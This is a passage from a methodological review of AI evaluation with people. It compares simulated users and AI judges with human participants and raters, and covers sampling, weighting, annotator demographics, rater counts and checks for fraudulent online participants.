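Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from the study's design, because the researchers used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to score the simulator. An agent that normally succeeds at a task one time in five will still fail all five runs about a third of the time. The task then counts as impossible, so any later success makes it look easier. Chance does not easily explain the fall from 60% to 39.0%, however. The agent averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks, so fresh runs should have raised the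 60% figure. An error of zero is also not a realistic target, since a similar measure in Zhou and colleagues' study came to 8 points when they compared people with people.

Simulated customers can make an agent look better than it is by volunteering every detail. They can also make it look worse, because they make mistakes and lack some of the ways people have of rescuing a conversation. The simulated user in the multi-turn study by Laban and colleagues, for example, never corrected a wrong assumption. In Zhou and colleagues' study, all four specialised simulators produced lower success rates than people did, and one of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

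A lower score therefore doesn't prove that a test is more realistic. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work in which AI assistants scored substantially lower with simulators trained on real conversations, and presents this as exposing hidden weaknesses. That may be true, but a simulator that can't follow its instructions would also lower scores. Zhou and colleagues think this happened with their specialised models.

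Conversations with simulated users and real users also fail for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users and 24.5% of those with real users, and the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A developer who studied only the simulated conversations would overestimate how common errors in carrying out requests are, and underestimate how common misunderstandings that a better agent might have caught are.

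The choice of simulator also affects the results. On the full set of retail tasks, the same agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when the researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer.

### Telling a simulator to act more like a person

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the flaws of a GPT-5-mini user simulator by changing its prompt. On 50 tasks, they instructed it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

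| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite word | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of the customer's words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages showing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
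| Similarity index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated users' politeness and how much information they gave early on moved closer to the human values. Their uncertainty rose past the human level, and their emotion fell despite the instruction. The agent's success rates with them also moved further from its success rates with real people.

This test used one model and one prompt, so it does not rule out a better prompt. But the researchers knew which behaviours to correct because they already had the human data. A developer without that data would have seen less polite, more hesitant customers and probably thought the simulation had improved.

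Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results. When they told the simulated user to limit polite words to one or two per conversation, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers and 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for Standard American English speakers. Giving the simulated user a typical local name and a home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India but increased it by 8.6 for Kenya. Some of this is probably noise, since the politeness instruction alone moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level.

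### A simulation that reached the opposite conclusion

In customer service, the simulators mostly got the size of an effect wrong. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) reports a case where the simulation and the human study led to different decisions. The researchers tested whether a system could learn someone's writing style from their edits. The system summarised an article, the user revised the summary for an audience such as young children, and the system used the revision when writing the next summary. The researchers compared two learning methods with a version that learned nothing.

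With GPT-4o as the user, both methods beat the version without learning after a single article. With people, one method brought no significant improvement across ten articles. The other did, but the researchers distrusted the result because everyone in that group seemed to have only cut sentences. They concluded that the methods were not worth the extra computation.

GPT-4o was easier to learn from because its edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's. Its revised summaries for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 88 for participants' summaries. At first it even rewrote summaries that were already suitable, until the researchers added a step to check whether any change was necessary.

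The human evidence in this study is weak. The analysis included only 30 of the 76 people recruited, in groups of 8 to 13, so a modest benefit could easily go undetected. The researchers removed 16 people for leaving the first summary unchanged, although that summary may simply have been good. The study provides convincing evidence that the simulated editor behaved differently from people, but weaker evidence that the learning methods don't work.

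### AI judges in place of raters

An AI judge is easier to check than a simulated user because it only rates finished answers or conversations, and people can rate the same items.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test for deciding whether an AI judge can replace human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 rated items, and works as follows:

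1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, check whose rating agrees better with the remaining annotators: the AI judge's or that of the person left out. A tie counts for both.
2. Test whether the AI judge does at least as well as that person, allowing for a margin that reflects how much cheaper it is.
3. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The AI judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

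Suppose the AI judge does better on 15 of 100 items, the annotator does better on 20, and they tie on 65, so the judge is 5 points behind. Calderon and colleagues used a margin of 20 points for experts, and with that margin the judge wins. They used 10 points for crowd workers, and with that margin the judge does not win, because 100 items are too few to rule out a shortfall of more than 10 points. The margin is wider for experts because they cost more. A developer may want a narrower margin where a wrong rating could hurt someone.

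On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, which involves comparing two chatbot conversations. Results also varied within a dataset. When rating photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed for colour-related features but performed poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

The models in that study are now old, and the test requires the same annotators to rate every item. This requirement rules out many preference studies, in which a large pool of participants give a few judgements each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes it. The new version repeatedly draws a few human ratings for each item, replaces one with the AI judge's rating, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If people's agreement is 0.6 on a scale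 where 1 is perfect, their disagreement is 0.4, so the mixed group's agreement must stay above 0.56.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, the AI judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35.3%). The pass rate rose to 47.3% when each model used whichever of five prompting methods suited it best. About 100 items were often enough for the test. The AI judge was sometimes an acceptable substitute but somewhat more often was not, depending mainly on the task.

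An AI judge can pass the test while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, because the test measures whether the judge preserves what annotators have in common. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group when such disagreement matters.

### Rwandan clinicians and five AI judges

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong in one field, health care. Local clinicians and five language models answered clinical questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Six Rwandan doctors rated a sample of the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, possible harm and understanding of local conditions. Five AI judges received the same criteria and four examples of human scores.

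The researchers counted a judge as equivalent on a criterion if its expected score was very likely within 0.2 points of the doctors'. Claude Opus 4.1, the best judge, was equivalent on 4 of the 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on 8 and GPT-5 too harsh on 8. Combining several judges with carefully chosen weights raised the number of equivalent criteria to 5.

All the AI judges failed on one criterion, the potential for demographic bias. The doctors found some in the answers, but the AI judges gave almost every answer a perfect score. Adding more AI judges cannot fix a problem that they all miss. Pairs of AI judges agreed with each other more than pairs of doctors did, and much more than AI judges agreed with doctors, so agreement between AI judges is poor evidence that they are right.

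Some judges also gave longer answers higher scores. For a standard increase in length, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 1.2 for the doctors and GPT-5, but 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini. Most judges' ratings differed more from the doctors' in Kinyarwanda than in English.

The doctors were more likely to give higher ratings to answers by other clinicians (odds ratio 2.65), which could reflect bias or qualities that the criteria missed. They also discussed their scores and settled most large disagreements, so the AI judges were compared with a negotiated consensus rather than typical individual ratings. The researchers did not try to improve the prompt.

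AI judges have done much better on narrower questions. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that a judge agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time when sorting answers to questions about surgery into four defined categories. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a panel of three AI judges agreed almost perfectly with two clinicians about whether a model had given in to a simulated emergency patient. But the panel never used the category "avoidance" in 95 conversations, while the clinicians used it for 5.3% and 10.5% of them. High agreement on the main question can therefore hide the fact that AI judges never use a rarer category.

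### Simulating widely and checking with people

People cost much more than AI models. In the Rwandan study, a doctor's rating cost $9.17 per answer, while a rating from the most expensive AI judge cost about 12 cents. Zhou and colleagues collected 495 conversations with people and more than 15,000 with simulators, running each of 31 simulators three times. Using people to test every small change to an agent would be too expensive for any research budget.

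Simulated users also make tests easier to repeat. A developer can test last week's agent and this week's with the same simulated customer, though the answers will still vary somewhat between runs. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) explains that replaying a recorded human conversation is no substitute, because a recorded "yes" or "that one" makes no sense if the new agent asks a different question. The paper recommends validating a simulated user like any other measuring instrument before relying on it.

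Safety is another reason to simulate users. People with ketoacidosis shouldn't have to test a chatbot, and developers can use simulated patients to find and fix faults in triage chatbots before anyone who is ill relies on them. Simulation can also help researchers decide which human study to run. Gröner and Chiou saw their simulated results level off early, so they gave participants 10 articles instead of 20 and dropped two of the four audiences.

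Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers compare agents broadly with simulated users, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. Developers should then report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions still hold. If they use human conversations to improve the simulator, they should evaluate it on separate human conversations. Seshadri and colleagues add that developers should use several simulators and, where possible, check the results against a demographically diverse group of people.

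How many conversations with real people a test needs depends on the question. If an agent succeeds about 64% of the time, 100 independent conversations give a margin of error of about 9 points either way. That would be enough to detect a simulator that inflated success by 14 points, as the most favourable one did in Zhou and colleagues' study, but not to separate two agents whose success rates differ by 5 points or to compare several groups of users.

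Neither customer-service study had people talk to more than one agent. A simulator that raises every agent's success rate by the same amount can still rank the agents correctly, but one that favors some agents over others can also get the ranking wrong. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their simulation with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the order of the simulators stayed roughly the same, but no participants talked to that agent. To support a ranking of agents, a human check needs to include at least two of them, preferably ones that the simulator ranks close together.

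## Deciding whom to recruit and how to weight their answers

Before recruiting anyone, a developer needs to decide which group the participants should represent. Survey researchers call this group the target population, and choosing a different one can reverse the result. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes poll results that a speaker presented at a workshop in Berkeley. AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

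### Choosing a target population

Developers improving an existing product usually start with its current users. These users bring real problems, and the product's logs show what they typed. But this group leaves out anyone who tried the product and gave up, or never tried it. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, suspect that ChatGPT's users are younger and better educated than society at large. A paid subscription narrows the group further, and some users are more inclined than others to click a feedback button. Dai used posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT to study its users, but calls this "a very particular choice" of public.

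The general public is a better target for a product that almost anyone might use. To reach people who aren't users, researchers have to recruit them, and they can then also ask participants why they preferred an answer and what they did with it. But more control makes the situation less natural, a drawback that Dai's workshop discussed. For example, someone paid to ask a chatbot about a rash may not have one.

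An AI system can affect people who never use it, such as a job applicant whose CV a model screens. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) start from everyone a system will affect. Since a developer can't ask all these people, the researchers suggest choosing a representative subset, perhaps with the methods that governments use to select citizens' assemblies. Alternatively, the people affected could elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children would need someone to speak for them.

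Developers recruit domain experts, such as pharmacists to check a dose, because they are likely to be right, whether or not they resemble the population. But a pharmacist can confirm the dose without knowing whether a worried parent will understand the explanation. The study by Tan and colleagues showed that clinicians' ratings can't replace patients' own, so a medical chatbot needs ratings from both groups.

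### What the judgements are for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a way to choose between these groups by distinguishing three roles that an annotator's judgement can play. In the extension role, annotators apply the developer's own views to cases the developer has no time to judge. In the evidence role, their judgements help the developer learn a fact or find out what a community thinks. In the authority role, they decide a question on behalf of a wider population, and the developer has a reason to follow their decision even if it disagrees.

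| Role | Whom to recruit | Example of a suitable question |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the developer would | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Is this medication dose correct? |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Is it offensive to repeat these song lyrics? |
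| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the chatbot take a side in a political controversy or decline? |

OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT fits the extension role, since Ouyang and colleagues selected annotators partly for how well they agreed with the researchers. Anthropic's early RLHF work fits the evidence role better. According to Coyne, the company chose crowd workers mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. "Jury learning" is an example of the authority role, because whoever deploys a classifier specifies which groups should determine its output and in what proportions.

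The same screening test can be useful for one purpose and harmful for another. If a company wants its chatbot to follow its own style guide, it makes sense to drop annotators who keep disagreeing with the company, but if it wants to learn what a community finds offensive, dropping them removes the evidence it needs. Coyne calls this conflict self-defeat and recommends a separate procedure for each quality instead of one pool of annotators for everything.

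Authority is the most demanding role. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no authority over anyone, and that a group can acquire it only if the group is random or representative and the developer has agreed to grant it. A panel of paid volunteers is not a random sample, and developers seldom promise to follow its decisions, so most panels today are better understood as evidence about what people prefer. Coyne writes about training data, but the distinction applies to testing too, because testers chosen for agreeing with a company are unlikely to reveal that the public disagrees.

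### Random samples, opt-in panels and quotas

In a random sample, each member of the target population has a known chance of selection. A researcher might draw addresses from a national register, write to those households and follow up with people who don't reply. Because the chances are known, the researcher can calculate how far the result is likely to be from the true figure, although refusals make the calculation less reliable.

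An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, so nobody knows how likely any given person was to join. Researchers often set a quota for each stratum to make the panel look more like the population. Volunteers fill these quotas, whereas in a stratified random sample the researcher draws people at random within each stratum.

Quotas and weights can correct the panel's age distribution, but they can't make its older members typical of older people. Suppose that half of people over 55 use chatbots regularly and half rarely do. The regular users choose model A over model B 60% of the time and the others choose it 30% of the time, which averages 45% for the age group. If an online panel has the right share of people over 55 but 90% of them are regular users, its figure for the group will be 57% (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30), which favors model A even though the age group as a whole favors model B.

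To fix this, the researcher would need to know how common regular chatbot use is in the population, ask panel members about it, and weight on that as well. Volunteers would still differ from everyone else in other ways, such as patience, curiosity or free time. Matching on ethnicity likewise works only to the extent that, within each ethnic group, the people who joined would answer like those who didn't.

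### A worked example of weighting

Weighting subgroup results by each group's share of the target population is called post-stratification. In this invented example, 1,000 panel members compare model A with model B, with no ties allowed:

| Age group | Share of panel | Share of population | A's win rate | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 60% | 30% | 62% | 0.5 |
| Middle | 30% | 33% | 55% | 1.1 |
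| Older | 10% | 37% | 41% | 3.7 |

The raw win rate, using the panel's shares, is 0.60 × 62 + 0.30 × 55 + 0.10 × 41 = 57.8%. The weighted rate, using the population's shares, is 0.30 × 62 + 0.33 × 55 + 0.37 × 41 = 51.9%. Most of A's apparent lead came from the panel having too many young people.

Each person's weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel, so each older participant counts as 3.7 people. This makes the result less certain, because it now depends heavily on only 100 participants. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish estimates the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would be as informative:

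effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights add up to 600 × 0.5 + 300 × 1.1 + 100 × 3.7 = 1,000. Their squares add up to 600 × 0.25 + 300 × 1.21 + 100 × 13.69 = 1,882. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 1,882, or about 531 answers.

With 1,000 equally weighted answers, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points, so the raw 57.8% would look like a clear win. With 531, it is about 4 points, and the weighted 51.9% doesn't show which model people prefer. Dai advises against reading more than one significant figure into a poll, which here would mean reporting that about half prefer A. The margin covers only chance variation. If the 100 older volunteers are unusual for their age, weighting doesn't correct for that, and it multiplies their influence by 3.7.

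Recruiting the right numbers from the start is better than weighting the answers later. A sample of 300 young, 330 middle and 370 older participants needs no weights, so its effective size is 1,000. Equal thirds would still give an effective size of about 993. Older volunteers may be harder to find and cost more to recruit, so researchers have to compare that cost with the information they would lose through heavy weighting.

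Petrova and colleagues combined both methods. They set quotas that gave them between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons from each of their 22 strata, so small groups were much larger in the study than in the population. They then estimated an overall score for each AI model and adjustments for each age, ethnic and political group, and averaged the adjustments using population shares:

population score = overall score + (1/√3) × (age + ethnicity + politics)

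Each term in the last brackets is a weighted average of that model's adjustments. The age term, for example, is the sum of each age group's adjustment times that group's share of the population. The factor 1/√3 keeps the three terms combined on the same scale as a single term. Because the adjustments are added together, this method can't detect a preference that exists only among, say, young Republicans. The researchers did not stratify by gender, education or income, so an imbalance in any of these could remain.

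### Language, access and pay

Weighting can't correct for a group that has no members on the panel. An online panel excludes people without internet access, and a study in English excludes people who can't read English. Even studies that recruit widely have this problem. The D3CODE dataset has offensiveness ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries, but the comments they rated were in English, so its participants in Egypt or China represent, at best, English readers in those countries.

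Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for safety datasets that recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. Of 1,062 candidate records, only eight qualified, and none of the eight used quotas for cultural background as well as for age, gender and ethnicity. Raters from many countries can also be culturally similar. One dataset had raters from 16 countries, but 97% of them came from a single "cultural zone", a group of countries with similar answers to a worldwide survey of values.

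Country of residence is also an imperfect guide to someone's background, since people move. In one dataset, the researchers found that country of birth predicted safety ratings better than country of residence. They recommend recording country of birth or longest residence. They distrust nationality because people with more than one may report whichever earns them more on a crowd platform.

Pay also affects who takes part. Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. People who can earn more elsewhere may stay away, leaving more students, carers and people between jobs. If they use chatbots differently from everyone else, the results will be biased even if the sample meets its age quotas exactly. Because $10 is worth much more in some other countries, a single worldwide rate may also attract different social groups in different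 countries.

This worry is plausible, but the effect has not been measured. Dai reports that the workshop's participants were unsure how to judge the effect of pay on who takes part. Some volunteers may join mainly out of curiosity, in which case the rate would matter less. A researcher could test this by offering different rates to randomly chosen panel members and comparing who accepts and how they answer. Higher pay could bring in people who would otherwise decline, but it also gives people more reason to lie about their age, country or job to qualify.

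### How much demographics explain

Quotas on age or ethnicity are useful only if people's answers differ along those lines. Saakyan and colleagues, two of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested this on their eight datasets. They treated each rating as a sum of parts:

rating = average + rater's tendency + item's effect + remainder

The second part captures how much stricter some raters are than others on every item. Age, gender and, where available, ethnicity explained 5.25% of the variance between raters on average. Cultural zone alone explained 5.08%, and when added to those demographics, it explained 4.64% of the remaining variance.

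These effects were statistically significant in most of the datasets, but small. Demographics explained only about 5% of the variation between raters in how strict they were. That variation excludes differences between items and disagreements about particular items.

How much the item being rated affects people's answers varies a lot by task. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), people labelled tweets as sexist or not. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, and demographics and unexplained error accounted for the other 8%. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had produced for a set of sentences. Leaving aside differences between the models, the annotator accounted for 29.1% of the variance, the item for only 7.3%, and particular annotators reacting differently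 to particular items for 22.9%.

Differences between models, which the emoji test was supposed to measure, accounted for just 0.7% of the total variation. Claude 3 Haiku came first when the researchers left out one annotator and last when they left out another. Three annotators are too few to estimate how much people in general differ, but the example shows how easily one person can change the result of a small test.

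Demographics can explain a small share of the variance even when a small group differs greatly from everyone else. If a group makes up a share p of the raters and its average is d standard deviations from everyone else's, the gap accounts for p × (1 − p) × d² of the variance. For a group that is 5% of the raters and a full standard deviation away, this is 0.05 × 0.95 × 1, or just under 5%. In the sexism study, too, demographics explained little overall, but the odds that annotators from Africa would label a tweet as sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group.

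### From groups to individuals

The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual thinks from a group average. In the worked example, older people chose model A 41% of the time, so a developer who assumed that every older user preferred model B would be wrong about two in five of them. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) tested whether adding components for each annotator's demographic groups to a model improved its predictions of individual ratings of toxic comments, and found no significant improvement.

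In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators on five tasks, including judging politeness and the safety of chatbot conversations. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's rating. One version received only the text. Others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number that let the model learn that person's rating habits.

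For annotators who had appeared in the training data, demographics improved the predictions, but the annotator's ID improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For new annotators, demographics brought almost no gain. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the improvement for annotators in the training data came mainly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique and so worked like an ID. The result suggests that someone's age and education are of little use in predicting how they will rate a given text, though a stronger model might find patterns that this one missed.

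Group differences may also appear only for certain items or combinations of characteristics. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive language in *Who and What?*. In two of them, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect on its own, but some had effects in combination. In one dataset, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. In another, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives but higher ratings among liberals, a difference that an average over all older people would hide.

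Such patterns may not hold for a new panel. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the annotators of D3CODE into halves with similar demographics, and only about half of the effects appeared in both. They also found an apparent effect of being Hindu that probably came from how items happened to be assigned to annotators. A developer should therefore be cautious about a group difference from a single study, especially if the researchers checked many characteristics.

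These findings weaken the case for treating one participant as representative of a group, but quotas can still be useful. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, age shifted the models' rankings more than ethnicity or politics did. A group average can matter when choosing a model for millions of people, even if it is nearly useless for predicting what one of them wants.

### How many people should rate each item

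If individuals differ this much, the usual three to five ratings per item may be too few. Pandita, Welty and colleagues report that range in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026). To find out how many ratings are needed, they repeatedly sampled items and raters from datasets with many ratings. Each time, they compared a simulated model that matched the human ratings with a worse one, made by randomly changing some of its ratings. They then looked for the smallest total number of ratings at which a statistical test could distinguish the two models.

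One dataset contains 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. With 30% of the worse model's ratings changed, a test that compared only the most common answer for each conversation needed 5,000 ratings, best arranged as 40 people on each of 125 conversations. For a test that compared the whole spread of answers, 1,000 ratings were enough, arranged as 100 people on each of 10 conversations. The second design needs fewer ratings because it uses the disagreement that the first discards, but ten conversations cover few topics, so a developer would probably want more conversations.

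For a dataset of toxic social media comments, by contrast, the best way to compare the most common answers was to collect one rating for each of 2,500 comments. Extra raters help when people disagree about an item, and extra items help when the items themselves differ. Across contested safety data, the best number of raters per item was often between 40 and 100, whereas earlier work had recommended more than 10.

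Researchers will also be too confident in their results if they treat one person's ratings of many items as independent opinions. In the toxicity data, each rater judged a batch of 20 comments, and a strict rater is strict on all 20. When the simulation treated these ratings as independent, 500 appeared to be enough for the most-common-answer test, but the test needed 2,500 when the simulation kept each rater's batch together.

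In open-ended comparisons like those of Petrova and colleagues, each participant has their own conversation, so only one person judges each conversation. Researchers can only add more people and conversations, and they can't tell whether a surprising vote came from an unusual person or an unusual conversation.

### Proportional shares or extra places for small groups

The simplest rule is to give each group the same share of the panel as it has of the population. Every person then has equal influence, and the panel's answers directly estimate what the population prefers. Coyne treats this rule as the default when annotators provide evidence about a community's views. It matters even more in the authority role, where being representative is part of what entitles the group to decide. It also limits the researchers' influence, since they could otherwise tilt an unweighted result by choosing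 which groups to enlarge.

Proportional panels give imprecise results for small groups. In a panel of 1,000, a group that makes up 5% of the population has 50 members, and the margin of error for that group is about 14 points. If 300 of the 1,000 panelists came from that group, the margin would be under 6 points. The researcher can then weight the group back down to 5% for the overall result, though this reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 771. This method resolves much of the dispute, because the number of people recruited from a group no longer determines the group's influence on the overall score.

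Another argument for oversampling is that some people notice harms that others miss. Coyne points out that a panel meant to help discover such harms needs a wide range of experience more than proportional numbers. Maurer and colleagues, for example, would have many women of different backgrounds rate slurs aimed at women.

Saakyan and colleagues tried to measure how much a narrow panel would miss. They divided countries into four quadrants, according to whether their values are more traditional or secular and whether they emphasize survival or self-expression more. They counted items that most people in exactly one quadrant would probably consider unsafe. One was a comment that began "Disgusting!" and asked how long the Roman Catholic Church would take to "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expression countries considered it harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expression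 countries did.

About 10% of items met this definition, so a panel without the relevant quadrant would probably have passed them as safe. The figure is rough, and some of these items will be false alarms, because three ratings from a quadrant were enough and an item counted if the estimated probability that only one quadrant considered it unsafe was above 0.5. The share fell to 3.4% at a threshold of 0.7 and to 0.4% at 0.9. The quadrants also group countries with very different cultures.

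González Barman and colleagues favour experiments that slightly over-represent marginalised groups, to see how much this changes a model's behaviour. They favour this partly because the text that models learn from under-represents these groups. But they acknowledge that someone has to decide which differences count. Gender, ethnicity, age, class and nationality are natural candidates, but there is no obvious place to stop. Someone also has to decide whether to exclude any views. They would exclude racist and sexist values from the instructions for annotators, and suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a starting point for setting such limits.

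How much influence a small group should have on the final decision remains in dispute, whichever voting rule is used to combine the answers. If a developer wants to know which model most people prefer, it makes sense to weight each group by its share of the population. Those weights are poorly suited to judging safety, because a serious harm to 5% of users barely changes an average. To assess safety, the developer can report each group's result separately and set a minimum standard that the model must meet for every group.

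Oversampling every group on every item would be expensive, so Saakyan and colleagues suggest using a language model to choose which items need a wider range of raters. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of sensitive items a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Their best model scored 0.72, only slightly better than the 0.67 from flagging every item. Models trained on one dataset also failed to identify sensitive items in two others, so a developer would first need ratings from a diverse panel on similar material.

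## Checking that participants are real, attentive and qualified

A quota of people over 55 is useful only if the people who fill it really are over 55. Researchers who recruit online rarely meet their participants, and some people who sign up are not who they say they are. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that researchers advertised in September 2025 through clinics, professional bodies and social media, without a vetted panel. They expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them.

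Panel companies and researchers try to prevent this with checks that run from when someone signs up until a researcher pays them, but every check also turns away some honest people.

### Identity and duplicate accounts

Panels that verify identity start by checking a new member's identity document. CloudResearch requires government ID and a matching selfie for its Connect panel, and Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* mentions "bank-grade" ID verification and more than 110 other checks. These are the companies' own descriptions. A document check stops people from opening accounts under invented names, but it doesn't show who later uses the account. CloudResearch concedes that an AI agent could get in with a stolen identity or a compromised account, though it thinks this would be hard on a large scale. The check also excludes people who have no valid document or won't share it with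 a company.

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold worker IDs for Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). CloudResearch sells protection against such accounts. Litman's team also showed pictures to MTurk workers with a record of poor data. The pictures were of objects with different names in American and Indian English, such as eggplant and brinjal. Of these workers, 96% gave the Indian names, which a bot would have had no reason to prefer, so they were probably people in India. In video interviews, the team met people who spoke little or no English and wanted to earn money from surveys.

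Companies look for people running several accounts by comparing network addresses and device fingerprints, the combinations of settings that distinguish one computer from another. This can wrongly flag members of a household or students on a campus network, but a shared location is still a useful warning sign. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, participants who seemed to have outsourced their answers were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant.

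### Screening questions

Screening questions check whether someone belongs to the group a study needs. They work well for honest people whose circumstances haven't changed since they joined the panel. They don't stop people from lying, and a question such as "Are you a nurse?" makes it obvious which answer leads to paid work.

Survey researchers call people "bogus respondents" if they make no effort to answer truthfully and only want to finish and collect the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a report from the Pew Research Center, notes that they disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. Researchers are keen to recruit both groups, so claiming to belong to one may qualify them for more surveys. Surveys also often measure Hispanic ethnicity with a yes/no question, and bogus respondents tend to answer yes to everything.

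False claims do the most damage in small groups. Suppose 50 of 1,000 volunteers belong to a group that a developer wants to oversample, and 2% of the other 950 falsely say they belong. That adds 19 impostors to the 50 real members, so 28% of the people who appear to be in the group are not. Quotas and weights cannot correct this.

Researchers sometimes notice impostors only when talking to them. In *Engagement and Influence of Food-Related Videos on Social Media*, the researchers suspected that seven people in their first two UK focus groups were ineligible. These participants gave vague answers and seemed unfamiliar with UK supermarkets, and some of their emails had timestamps from other time zones.

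### Checking expertise

Vetting experts takes much longer. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI chose professionals from 44 occupations to write realistic work tasks. Candidates needed at least four years' experience and a strong résumé, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Those who passed had 14 years' experience on average. Qualified people still disagree, though. When experts compared finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them, they agreed with one another 71% of the time.

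*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a benchmark of medical triage advice, recruited ten physicians through Centaur Labs, a commercial labelling platform. The platform trained them on three example cases that were not used in the study. Physicians in the US earned $200 an hour and those elsewhere $125, whereas Petrova and colleagues paid their general participants £9.

Physicians who review AI answers can differ widely in experience. The 160 physicians who reviewed medical answers for *SafeMed-R1* (2026) came from 14 specialties, but 47% were in their first or second year of residency, the training that follows medical school, and another 43% were later-year residents. Residents can probably spot a plainly wrong answer, but a developer who needs a specialist's judgement should ask how senior the reviewers are.

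Experts also need to be good at the task, which may be new to them. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, interviewed candidates for 30 to 45 minutes for *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025). It then paid the best candidates to take a one-to-two-hour test in writing prompts and scoring criteria, and later dropped weak performers. *Xpertbench* (2026) required a subject exam and a trial of the work. *AgenticVBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on video editing, screened about 50 candidates with a portfolio review, a short video interview and a practice exercise, and accepted 20. Tests like these can exclude an excellent surgeon who writes poor prompts, which makes sense if the job is to write prompts but not if it is to judge whether a treatment is safe.

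Many researchers leave the vetting to a vendor. The vendors for *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) checked experts' skills and past employers, and a recruiter or an AI system interviewed the experts. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* recruited nurses and physicians from a paid online panel. These participants reported their own professions, and nobody independently checked their licences or employers.

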